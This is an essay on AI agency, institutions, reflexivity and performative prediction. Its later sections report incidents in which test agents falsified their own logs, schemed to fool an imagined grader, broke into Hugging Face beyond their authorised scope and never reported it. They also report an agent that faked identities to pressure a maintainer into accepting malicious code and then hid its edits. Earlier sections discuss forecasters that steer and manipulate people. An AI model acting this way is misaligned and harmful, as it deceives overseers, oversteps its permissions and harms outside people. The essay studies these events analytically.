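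An agent's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the best policy can differ with that choice. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables go into the causal model. Goals are even harder to pin down, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly like a device whose purpose is to set the room to 20 degrees. A fixed rule that maps each input to an output may count as adaptive because its outputs vary, or as rigid because the rule never changes.

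Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. *Agency in Physics* (2020) reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. When a physicist writes that an agent compresses a gas, the agent might be a person pushing a piston or wind pushing air down a mountainside, and the same laws apply. The word "agent" marks the system whose own physical causes the physicist leaves out.

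*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes ranking systems by how they process information and reserving agency for those capable of the highest of three classes of processing. Even if that works, it would establish which systems have agency but not where each one's boundary lies.

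Frame-dependence also supports the social view less than it might seem to. If no boundary between agent and environment is privileged, the agent is not naturally inside society or outside it. A frame that treats an AI's developer, its bank and the courts as its environment is as legitimate as one that treats the AI as part of all three. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as one possible way to choose a frame, but different frames are useful for different purposes, and a thief would find it useful to treat herself as separate from the bank.

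Social abilities provide better support. A cashier's ability to accept deposits on behalf of a bank consists in how customers, colleagues and courts will treat what she does, so examining her body would not reveal it. The same is true of the ability to sign a contract or own a van. An AI that left other people out of its self-model would be wrong about what it can do, as Mona's troubles with Sweden's digital identification system suggest. An accurate self-model would therefore include social relations, whichever theory of boundaries is right.

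### Intelligence as a property of groups

The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his 2025 Antikythera book *What Is Intelligence?*, that humanity is already superintelligent as a group, while individuals are only "smart-ish". In a study the chapter cites, most people could not draw a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain in the right places, even if they cycled often. City dwellers, like the cells of a body, cannot survive alone. Agüera y Arcas counts AI among the few major evolutionary transitions, in which things that once lived separately combine into a larger whole, divide the labour and develop new ways of storing and passing on information. He adds that AI depends on people, wheat, cows and human culture even more than humans do.

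E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a November 2025 talk that corporations, democracies and religions have been superintelligences for thousands of years, because they can do what no person can do alone. Harvard Gazette reported the talk in *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. One of his examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Line workers can't learn everything about how a car gets built, but they became better at improving their own step when they received well-chosen information about the wider process. Weyl warned that if engineers separate digital systems from people, the systems become dangerous, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable, and useless, because they have no place in production.

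Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, look for social interaction within a single model. They draw on an earlier experiment with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning resembled a debate between perspectives that question, check and reconcile one another's claims. By prompting and amplifying the debate, the experimenters found that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, but the behaviour becomes more frequent when training rewards a model only for correct answers.

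These are good reasons to doubt that one mind would improve itself in isolation, but weaker reasons to expect that the society in question will include humans. The same paper describes agents that copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and merge the results. A group of copies might supply all the debate and division of labour that an AI needs. Evans and colleagues expect mixed societies because eight billion people will start them off, but that reason applies only to how the societies begin. An AI could also depend on humans without treating them as members of its society, just as people depend on cows without giving them a say in running the farm.

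Agüera y Arcas also argues against the idea that intelligence means maximising a single quantity. He cites experiments from 1969 in which the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that people's preferences can run in a circle. Tversky compared them to a car buyer who sets out to pay $2,089 for the plainest model, adds one accessory after another because each seems cheap, arrives at $2,593, and then wants the plain car again. If each step had taken the buyer to something he valued more, he could not have ended up back at the plain car. Omohundro regarded such circles as mistakes that competition would remove, but Agüera y Arcas takes them as evidence that living things never worked by maximising.

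The argument is sound against an agent that always moves to a state it ranks higher on one fixed scale. It doesn't work against an agent that maximises a total over time, as AIXI does, because such an agent would keep going round a loop if each trip earned a point. What evolution produced is also limited evidence about what engineers could build. His point holds against the claim that a capable agent must be a maximiser by definition, but not against the more modest claim that somebody may build one.

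### What a model gets from human writing

A more specific argument for the social view applies to language models, because they learn from human writing. Evans and colleagues call every parameter of a language model "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". Human writing is full of people acting in roles. Judges give reasons, customers complain and clerks apologise for delays. To predict such writing well, a model has to learn what each role allows and requires. It later acts by producing more text of the same kind, so it can take up these roles from the start.

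The paper builds on this to propose what it calls institutional alignment. Developers now correct models mainly by training them on human judgments of their answers. The paper compares this to a parent correcting a child, a method that won't scale to billions of agents. A courtroom, by contrast, works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are defined positions that different people can fill, and the paper recommends building digital equivalents.

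But human writing also records how swindlers talk. Agüera y Arcas points to Sydney, a chatbot persona that could be jealous, controlling and possessive when users prompted it to be. He thinks a model needs to be able to represent such behaviour because it must deal with people who sometimes behave that way. A model trained on human text therefore learns to imitate both honest and corrupt clerks. Which one it imitates depends on later training and on the situation.

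An agent might also take a relational view of itself and draw a much less friendly conclusion. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, a self-published essay, agrees that boundaries between agents are arbitrary and that intelligence is a relationship to a world full of other intelligent beings. But Bruiger holds that a true agent produces and maintains itself as an organism does, and that its only final goal is its own existence. It would therefore treat a human command as a request it could refuse. The claim about organisms is doubtful, since parents and soldiers sometimes choose to die for others. Still, the essay shows that one can accept the relational premises without expecting the agent to be loyal.

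### Accepting a rule and dealing with a person

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between external and internal points of view on rules. Someone who watches a road junction for long enough could work out that cars stop at a red light and that drivers who don't stop get into trouble. This observer has the external point of view and sees the light as a sign that cars will probably stop. Most drivers have the internal point of view and treat the light as a signal to stop. They use the rule as a standard, criticise themselves and others for breaking it, and regard such criticism as justified.

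People can accept a rule in this sense without thinking it morally right. Hart allowed that they may accept a legal system out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, unreflective habit or a wish to do as others do. He also described an observer who accurately reports that a group accepts its rules from the internal point of view, without accepting them himself. Anthropologists often do this, and an AI could too, so even a perfect understanding of how participants think would not make it a participant.

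Hart thought a legal system could exist even if most private citizens merely obeyed it, as long as its officials accepted the rules for identifying, changing and applying the law. This matters for the uses Evans and colleagues have in mind, such as an AI that audits companies' hiring software for a labour department. An AI that fills in forms only to avoid a fine may be tolerable as an applicant for a permit, but it would be much more worrying as the official who decides on permits.

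P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* distinguishes the participant attitude towards people from the objective attitude. We take the participant attitude in ordinary dealings, when we resent an insult, feel grateful for a kindness, forgive, or feel guilty about our own actions. To take the objective attitude is to see someone as a thing to manage, treat, cure or train. Strawson observed that you can fight or even negotiate with a person you see this way, but you can at most pretend to reason with them. The AI in the bargaining arguments could keep every contract it signed while taking a wholly objective attitude to everyone it signed with.

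Doctors and tired parents take the objective attitude for a while, but Strawson doubted that human beings could live by it permanently, because it would rule out ordinary human relationships. Nobody knows whether this claim about human nature has a parallel in AI. An AI can take the objective attitude towards people, and people can also take it towards an AI. Strawson noted that parents shift between the objective and participant attitudes with a young child, who is only gradually becoming able to take part in ordinary relationships. A developer who monitors, resets and retrains a model is managing it in much the sense he meant, and a model's view of its social relations would have to include this to be accurate.

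### The embezzler

Being part of an institution doesn't by itself show that an agent has reason to uphold it. An embezzler is part of the bank she steals from, and she relies on her job, her password and her knowledge of who checks which accounts to steal. By the definition in *Cartesian Frames*, she is as much a subagent of the bank as her honest colleagues are. She may even have a better model of her own social position than they do, because she has to avoid getting caught.

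One candidate is that she shares the bank's goals. Suppose she can take 1,000, and the bank will lose 1,500 once it has paid for the investigation and lost some customers. If $w$ is the weight she gives to each unit of the bank's loss, compared with a unit of her own gain, the theft is worth

$$1000 - 1500\,w,$$

so she leaves the money alone only if $w$ is above two-thirds. Owning a tenth of the bank would give her a $w$ of 0.1, and the theft would still be worth 850 to her. Most embezzlers presumably want their bank to stay in business. A weak common interest protects an institution from members who would destroy it for a small gain, but not from members who steal a little at a time.

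Identification with the whole is more demanding. If she frames the question as what "we" should do, where "we" means everyone in the bank, she counts her gain and the bank's loss together, and the theft wastes 500. This gives her a reason not to steal, but it might also give her a reason to launder money for the bank's benefit. What she has reason to do depends on which whole she identifies with. An AI could identify with its user, its developer, the human race, or the other copies of itself, which share its training and are in some ways the most natural choice. The arguments about frames don't help to choose between these, because they are compatible with all of them.

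The remaining candidate is Hart's account, on which the teller has a reason not to take customers' money if she accepts the rule against it as a standard for her own conduct, even when nobody would ever know. Her membership in the bank matters to a limited extent, because it determines which rules apply to her. Customers, for example, have no duty to balance the till at the end of the day. But her reason comes mainly from accepting the rule, and that acceptance doesn't follow from any fact about the boundary between her and the bank. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, an agent could understand the bank completely and still not accept its rules.

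Acceptance might begin with reading human text, which could give a model something like Hart's unreflective habit. Developers can try to strengthen that habit by training. Institutions could help by offering an AI a role to accept, something Mona mostly lacked. Whether any of this produces acceptance or only a good imitation of it is an empirical question.

### A reply on behalf of the social view

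The position of Evans and colleagues suggests a good answer to the case of the embezzler, though they don't discuss it themselves. An embezzler breaks one set of rules but follows hundreds of others. She stops at red lights, keeps her promises to her friends, gives reasons when she argues, and would be indignant if somebody robbed her. Even the money she steals is worth having only because other people accept the rules that make it money. She mostly lives from the internal point of view, and her crime is an exception. If AIs learn to act by learning human practices, it is natural to expect that they will accept most rules and sometimes break them. Anyone who predicts an agent with no internal point of view at all should explain what would remove it.

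This is persuasive against the idea of a complete outsider. It replaces the outsider with a corrupt insider, a more familiar danger that banks have long guarded against with audits, divided duties and second signatures. Those methods rely on most of the staff being honest, on the auditors being about as clever as the thieves, and on the staff being different people. If a thousand cashiers are copies of one model, a situation that tempts one may tempt them all, including the one who countersigns. Evans and colleagues want AI systems with distinct values to check one another, on the principle that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, and such checks would be particularly necessary in a bank staffed by copies.

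The reply also assumes that the habits a model picks up from human writing will survive later training for results. In the research that Evans and colleagues describe, the nearest thing to evidence comes from reasoning models, which argued with themselves more when they were rewarded only for correct answers. This kind of training can therefore strengthen a social habit that helps to produce the answer. The experiments did not test habits that would get in the way of the result, such as turning down a safe and profitable bribe.

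## Whether an institution can be optimised by an agent it reacts to

The arguments so far are about what a capable agent would want from human institutions, and most rest on the assumption that it could rearrange them if it tried. An older line of thought, first applied to governments, gives reason to doubt this, because people respond to whoever is trying to rearrange them.

### Pieces that move themselves

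In *The Man of System*, a passage from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith describes a politician who imagines he can arrange the members of a society as easily as a hand arranges chess pieces. Chess pieces move only when somebody moves them, but in society "every single piece has a principle of motion of its own". Smith writes that the game will go on easily if people are inclined to move the way the legislator wants, and miserably if they are not.

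This objection applies to a planner who overlooks how people will act, so it leaves open whether a better-informed planner could succeed. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could be well enough informed. The necessary knowledge is spread among people who each know a little about their own circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half-empty. Prices let them coordinate without pooling what they know. When a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why the price rose.

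Better data might solve part of Hayek's problem, but not the problem Robert Lucas described in 1976. Lucas argued that economists can't judge a new policy by fitting a model to past behaviour, because people chose that behaviour in response to the old policy. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of surprise inflation. If people have long expected 2 percent inflation, unemployment will have been 4 percent in years when inflation was 4 percent. A government that takes this for a fixed trade-off may decide to hold inflation at 4 percent. Workers and firms then come to expect 4 percent and write it into their wage agreements, so unemployment returns to 5 percent while inflation stays at 4 percent.

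This property is called reflexivity. A reflexive system changes in response to predictions about it and to policies meant to control it. Share prices are reflexive because forecasts can change them, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains.

### Can a published forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reflexivity made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

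In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct. Let $f$ be the published forecast and $R(f)$ the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if it is a fixed point of the reaction, meaning that

$$f^* = R(f^*).$$

Two conditions guarantee that such a forecast exists. The outcome must lie within fixed limits, as a candidate's share of the vote does, and the reaction must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Simon's argument uses a square graph with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Plotting the outcome for each forecast gives an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, which must touch the diagonal somewhere.

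But the proof doesn't show where the lines meet. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster must know the whole reaction to find the correct forecast, including how far people will believe it. Each degree of belief has a different correct forecast, and the forecaster may never discover any of them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

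Continuity can fail too. Suppose a bridge will close unless the council repairs it, and the council repairs it only if the published chance of closure is at least 50 percent. A forecast of 50 percent or more keeps the bridge open, and a lower one lets it close, so no published forecast can be accurate.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets round this by letting the forecaster randomise. He proves that an algorithm can always find accurate forecasts efficiently, however abruptly people react, provided that outcomes are bounded and the forecast affects the outcome but not the information it rests on. Accurate here means that forecasts match outcomes on average, overall and within chosen groups. A forecaster that announced 49 or 51 percent at random for a series of such bridges would be almost accurate in this sense, since half the bridges would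 close. But the public could not learn which ones by taking the forecasts at face value. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and explain none of the variation in outcomes, even where a different forecaster would have made much smaller errors.

### A forecast for quiz night

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Developers usually retrain a model on newer data when its predictions become less accurate, and Perdomo and colleagues asked under what conditions repeated retraining would converge.

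Suppose the AI that runs a café publishes a forecast of attendance at its weekly quiz. People like a lively room, so attendance averages 10 plus half the forecast. The AI begins by forecasting 0, and 10 people come. It then forecasts 10 and gets 15, forecasts 15 and gets 17.5 on average, and so on towards 20, where forecast and attendance agree. If $b$ is the strength of the reaction, each refit follows the rule

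$$f_{t+1} = 10 + b\,f_t, \qquad\text{with a fixed point at}\qquad f^* = \frac{10}{1-b}.$$

Each refit multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $b$. When $b$ is one half, the error halves every week.

When $b$ is 1.5, the same procedure gives 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and the numbers keep growing. The formula now puts the fixed point at −20, but a quiz can't have negative attendance, and refitting moves the forecast away from that point. If the room holds 100 people, growth stops at 100. The AI then forecasts 100, and 100 people come. This capped version meets both of the 1954 conditions, but the AI reached a correct forecast only by filling the room.

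Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the reaction is weak enough compared with how sharply the measure of error curves. For squared error in this example, the reaction must be below 1. They also show that refitting can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. With a jump like the council's decision about the bridge, for example, refitting would alternate forever between forecasts of 0 and 100 percent.

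*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that forecasts settle in more cases when the model is refit on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Suppose the café's customers hate crowds, so that attendance is 50 minus 1.5 times the forecast, or zero if that is negative. An AI that uses only last week's attendance forecasts 0, 50, 0, 50 and never settles. If it averages the last two weeks, its forecasts swing less and less and approach 20, where the forecast equals attendance.

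Settling down isn't always good, however. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) discusses the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options, which sociologists found had "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. The paper argues that people who deploy predictive models should keep engaging with the institutions they affect instead of looking for an equilibrium. The full quiz room gives this view some support, since a correct forecast can still have undesirable consequences.

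### From predicting to steering

So far the café's AI has treated each week's attendance as a fact to be learned. An agent that knows its forecasts have effects can take those effects into account when choosing a forecast. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of success accordingly. With squared error, they are

$$f_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D(f_{\text{stable}})}\big[(y-f)^2\big], \qquad f_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D(f)}\big[(y-f)^2\big].$$

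- $y$ is the outcome, and $D(f)$ is the distribution of outcomes that follows when the forecaster publishes $f$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, and $\arg\min$ picks the forecast with the smallest average error.
- A stable forecast is the best one for the outcomes that it brings about itself. An optimal forecast is the best one when each candidate is judged by the outcomes that it would bring about.

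An adaptation of their coin-flip example shows the difference. A bank's AI forecasts how likely a group of borrowers is to repay, and the bank offers better terms when the forecast is higher. The true chance of repayment is 70 percent plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. The stable forecast is about 72.2 percent, which exactly matches the chance of repayment it produces. But the forecast with the smallest expected error is 75 percent, even though only 72.5 percent of borrowers then repay. This forecast overstates the chance of repayment by 2.5 percentage points, but it also makes repayment more certain and therefore easier to predict.

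This matters for oracle AI, a system that only makes predictions and doesn't act on goals of its own. Developers might hope to keep it honest with a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting what it believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for any such rule, people can react to forecasts in ways that make the best-scoring forecast different from the one that comes true. An oracle trained to maximise its score could therefore learn to influence the world even if nobody gave it any goal beyond its score.

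Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" and "steering" for the two ways to get a small error. An agent that steers need not aim for accuracy. If the café's AI wants 30 people at the quiz and knows that the reaction is one half, it can publish a forecast of 40 to get them. Planners fail when they ignore reflexivity, as Lucas's government did, but they can use it if they understand it. To use it, an agent needs to know how people respond to what it says. That knowledge is part of an accurate self-model, so a more accurate self-model can make the agent better at manipulating people.

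Companies already steer people in this way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an online experiment in which consistently ranking the top search result lower changed its traffic by as much as 66 percent. Under plausible assumptions about where a shopping site's visitors come from, they estimate that Google could influence about 30 percent of a competitor's traffic. Google controls the order of results and can measure clicks, so it can do this without a theory of society.

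Steering through forecasts may become less effective once people notice that the forecasts are too high, a drawback that rearranging search results may not have. If the café's customers then react half as strongly, a forecast of 40 brings in only 20 people, and the AI has to publish 80 to get 30. This is Lucas's problem again, because people chose how to react to forecasts under the old policy. But a sufficiently capable agent could foresee this too. It might exaggerate only when a full room mattered most, or attract people by some means that nobody traced to it.

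A forecaster's power also depends on who is listening. Palacio-Vera contrasts "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, with "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic jams are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. When a significant share of the group are hermits, a public forecast can be correct if a private one could have been. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even if a correct private one is not, since predicting a bank run, for example, may be enough to cause it.

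### Two recent arguments about AI

Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that society is not an object of optimisation. A policy may raise national income but destroy a traditional livelihood, and an economist who measures income may have no way to record that loss. On Takahashi's account, society corrects its mistakes because different people notice different problems, and dissent, minority rights and courts keep their complaints from being ignored. An AI that optimised society by a single measure would miss every error the measure leaves out. Takahashi compares this to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it fails on new cases.

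Takahashi also rejects the idea that an AI should govern because it sees more than people do, and finds the same idea in Plato's philosopher-king and in the central planners whom Hayek criticised. Detecting more errors doesn't give an AI the authority to decide which ones matter. It should instead mediate by setting out the options and showing which concerns each one neglects, then leave the decision to people and their institutions.

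This is a good reason for people not to hand government over to an AI, but a weaker reason to think an AI could not seize government and use it. An AI that optimised society by a single measure might ruin society's ability to correct itself and still achieve what it wanted. If it wanted digits of pi, losing that ability would matter only where the AI relied on it, perhaps to keep the power stations running. A more far-sighted agent might avoid the mistake Takahashi describes by keeping courts and a free press for the useful information they supply, but it would still be treating both as instruments.

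In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) accepts that superintelligent AI might cause human extinction, but thinks developers could reduce the risk by making it humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble AI would take seriously the chance that it is wrong, just as a professor who is an expert on Kant can accept that an undergraduate might be right about a passage. A cautious one would take small steps and wait to see how people react. A multilateral one would seek the support of others, including people and AIs with different goals, before acting.

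Schwitzgebel objects that standard decision theory makes everyone "a decider for the world". Even if 99 percent of agents think one outcome is better, one dissenter is enough to bring about the other if a single agent can do it. He also appeals to Edmund Burke, who argued after the French Revolution that existing institutions have proved themselves over time and that sudden change has consequences nobody can foresee. Schwitzgebel thinks Burke's argument would apply even to a superintelligence if it had rivals. To predict another superintelligence, it might have to carry out all of that system's reasoning, and the other might be trying to do the same to it.

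This kind of caution has some mathematical support. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that a forecaster who knows exactly how people will react should correct for it in full, but that when the reaction is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased. Suppose the café's AI knows only that the reaction averages one half, with a standard deviation of one quarter. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is then 16, although attendance will average 18. A larger forecast would multiply a reaction that the AI can't predict, so the AI does better by having less influence. This restraint comes from uncertainty, so it disappears as the AI learns, and the forecast returns to 20 once the AI knows the reaction exactly.

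Uncertainty can also push an agent the other way. The bank's AI improved its score by making repayment more certain, and an agent that couldn't predict its rivals might try to disable them or leave people fewer choices. Schwitzgebel's AI would not do this, because he specifies that real multilaterality rules out manipulation. His proposal therefore depends on whether developers can instil real multilaterality, which would require them to distinguish an AI that seeks people's agreement from one that manufactures it. Schwitzgebel also suggests a Daoist superintelligence that would value human life as a nature lover values wild animals. A commenter, Jared Harris, worries that this could become invisible manipulation of the less powerful, and Schwitzgebel is inclined to agree.

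### What would still limit a very capable agent

An advanced AI could collect far more information than any planner Hayek imagined, including things people tell an assistant but would never tell a census taker. But it would have no record of how people respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that developers can observe the data a model produces by changing people's behaviour only after they deploy it. The agent would therefore have to experiment on society, which takes time and may alert people to what it is doing.

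Finding the best policy could also take a great many experiments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one method that assumes little about how people react. Under its guarantee, halving the average shortfall from the best policy can take about 8 times as many trials if the policy has one adjustable setting, and about 1,000 times as many if it has eight. If the agent already has a model of how people react, halving the statistical part of the error takes only about four times as much data, however many settings there are, but any mistake in the model itself remains. An accurate theory of human behaviour is therefore very useful to an agent that wants to steer people, though it becomes less useful whenever people change how they react.

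People can also steer the agent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a theorem about users who agree to plant an unusual signal, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, so that a learning system comes to associate it with the result they want. If a share $\alpha$ of users take part and the signal would otherwise turn up in a share $\xi$ of cases, the plan succeeds with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi.$$

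If 1 percent of users take part and the signal otherwise occurs once in a thousand cases, that comes to about 90 percent. The theorem assumes that the system keeps learning from whatever its users give it. An agent that expected the trick could discard suspicious data, but it would then lose some of what it could have learned from the honest data.

Competition can also limit how far an agent can steer people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure called performative power, which is the largest average change a firm can make to its users' data with a single action. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power to steer, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because users can leave either firm for the other. Advanced AIs would restrain one another this way only if people could switch between them, which they can't do with an institution like a tax office, and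 if the AIs did not collude. Copies of one model with the same goals may not compete with each other.

Schwitzgebel's argument about rivals relies on limits to computation. A finite agent has to use summaries, which are least reliable when they describe something equally clever that is changing its plans in response. This protects AIs of similar ability from each other much better than it protects people from AIs, because people reason slowly and have habits, and an agent could often predict them well enough without simulating them in detail.

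These limits apply most strongly to an agent that wants to bring a whole society into a particular state and keep it there. Many goals require much less. To get a permit by bribery, the café's AI has to predict only one clerk and perhaps one auditor. An agent that only wanted people to stop interfering with it might not need to predict how they would react if it could get rid of them, though it would then lose whatever they had been doing for it.

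## How existing AI agents have treated rules, institutions and one another

No AI agent can yet rearrange a society, but agents already encounter rules that obstruct what they are trying to do. Their behaviour gives some evidence of how well they understand their own position, and of how they treat human institutions and the rules they make among themselves.

### What models know about themselves

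In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models have information about their own behaviour that an observer could not get by watching them. They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to make the same predictions from a record of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, so it seems to have had some information that the record did not contain. The researchers could not get this result on more complex tasks.

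In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could detect their own internal states. He found the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. The experiment did not test whether a model understands its place among other agents.

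The largest body of evidence on that question comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

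The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions the investigators could examine, and could remove non-public information from what they published. They say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

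The transcripts were too long for three people to read. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and found that these reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified parts of the record of its own actions. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had deactivated, so nobody could test how that model would behave in a slightly different situation.

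The agents' understanding of their own situation was uneven. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by an unintended route. OpenAI had set up no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. The agents correctly guessed that a grader would trust other log files than the ones they could edit. Yet they took little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a grader with the full transcript could also have read.

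The agent PHASEONE10841 started the main message board. When others began to post, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It apparently did not realise how far its own messages had prompted them to post.

The agents understood one another much better. They wrote in strings of abbreviations that look almost unreadable, but other agents often understood them at once. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. If so, it is an example of functional similarity, the degree to which two agents' policies carry information about each other. Such an agent could understand its copies well and still misunderstand the people who set its test.

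### Rules that people had set

Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that it would fail if it used another approach. This made success impossible for many agents. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

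Agents with impossible tasks looked for a general way to deceive the grader they imagined, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. METR had an AI classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
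| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Agents often attacked with no clear idea of how it would help, just looking for something useful.

The agents knew that nobody had authorised the attack. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, noted that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

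A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but didn't because of the ethical risk, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the third agent complied.

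The veto came from an agent called 38148C, and an agent with the same handle had earlier given the board Hugging Face credentials. If they were one agent, it objected to misleading a researcher but not to breaking into a company's systems, which makes it hard to classify simply as an agent that respects human rules or one that doesn't.

No agent in the transcripts reported the attack to a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered reporting the misconduct they saw. Some of these decided that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way. One remarked that there was no user to notify. These agents had no obvious position from which to raise an alarm, much as Mona, the AI running a café in Stockholm, had no recognised role in Swedish business. A reporting channel might have made a difference, though agents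 that didn't look for one might not have used it.

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a second case from the same month. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about one in five of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

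Most of the 19 actions were part of a single agent's sustained effort to get a malicious change into a public open-source project, whose rules require a human maintainer to approve new code. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer for approval. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

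This agent understood the institution well enough to know that approval mattered and that several voices would be more persuasive than one. It treated approval as something to get by any means that worked.

AISI says that the agent used deception to complete its task. Nobody had told it to do so, but nobody had explicitly forbidden social engineering either. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had no solution within the permitted limits. This is only part of the explanation, because some agents behaved the same way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional scenario. This matters because an agent may treat a rule differently if it knows that breaking it will harm a real person.

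### Rules the agents made

On the message board, the OpenAI agents developed institutions of their own, including a convention of keeping personal inboxes. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a directory where others could leave it messages and announced it to everyone, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main board too crowded and created its own inbox, apparently without having seen the first. Two agents working on the same task began to post there. Other inboxes followed, and one agent copied the idea after inspecting a neighbour's inbox and seeing why it was convenient. That agent's inbox eventually held 124 entries.

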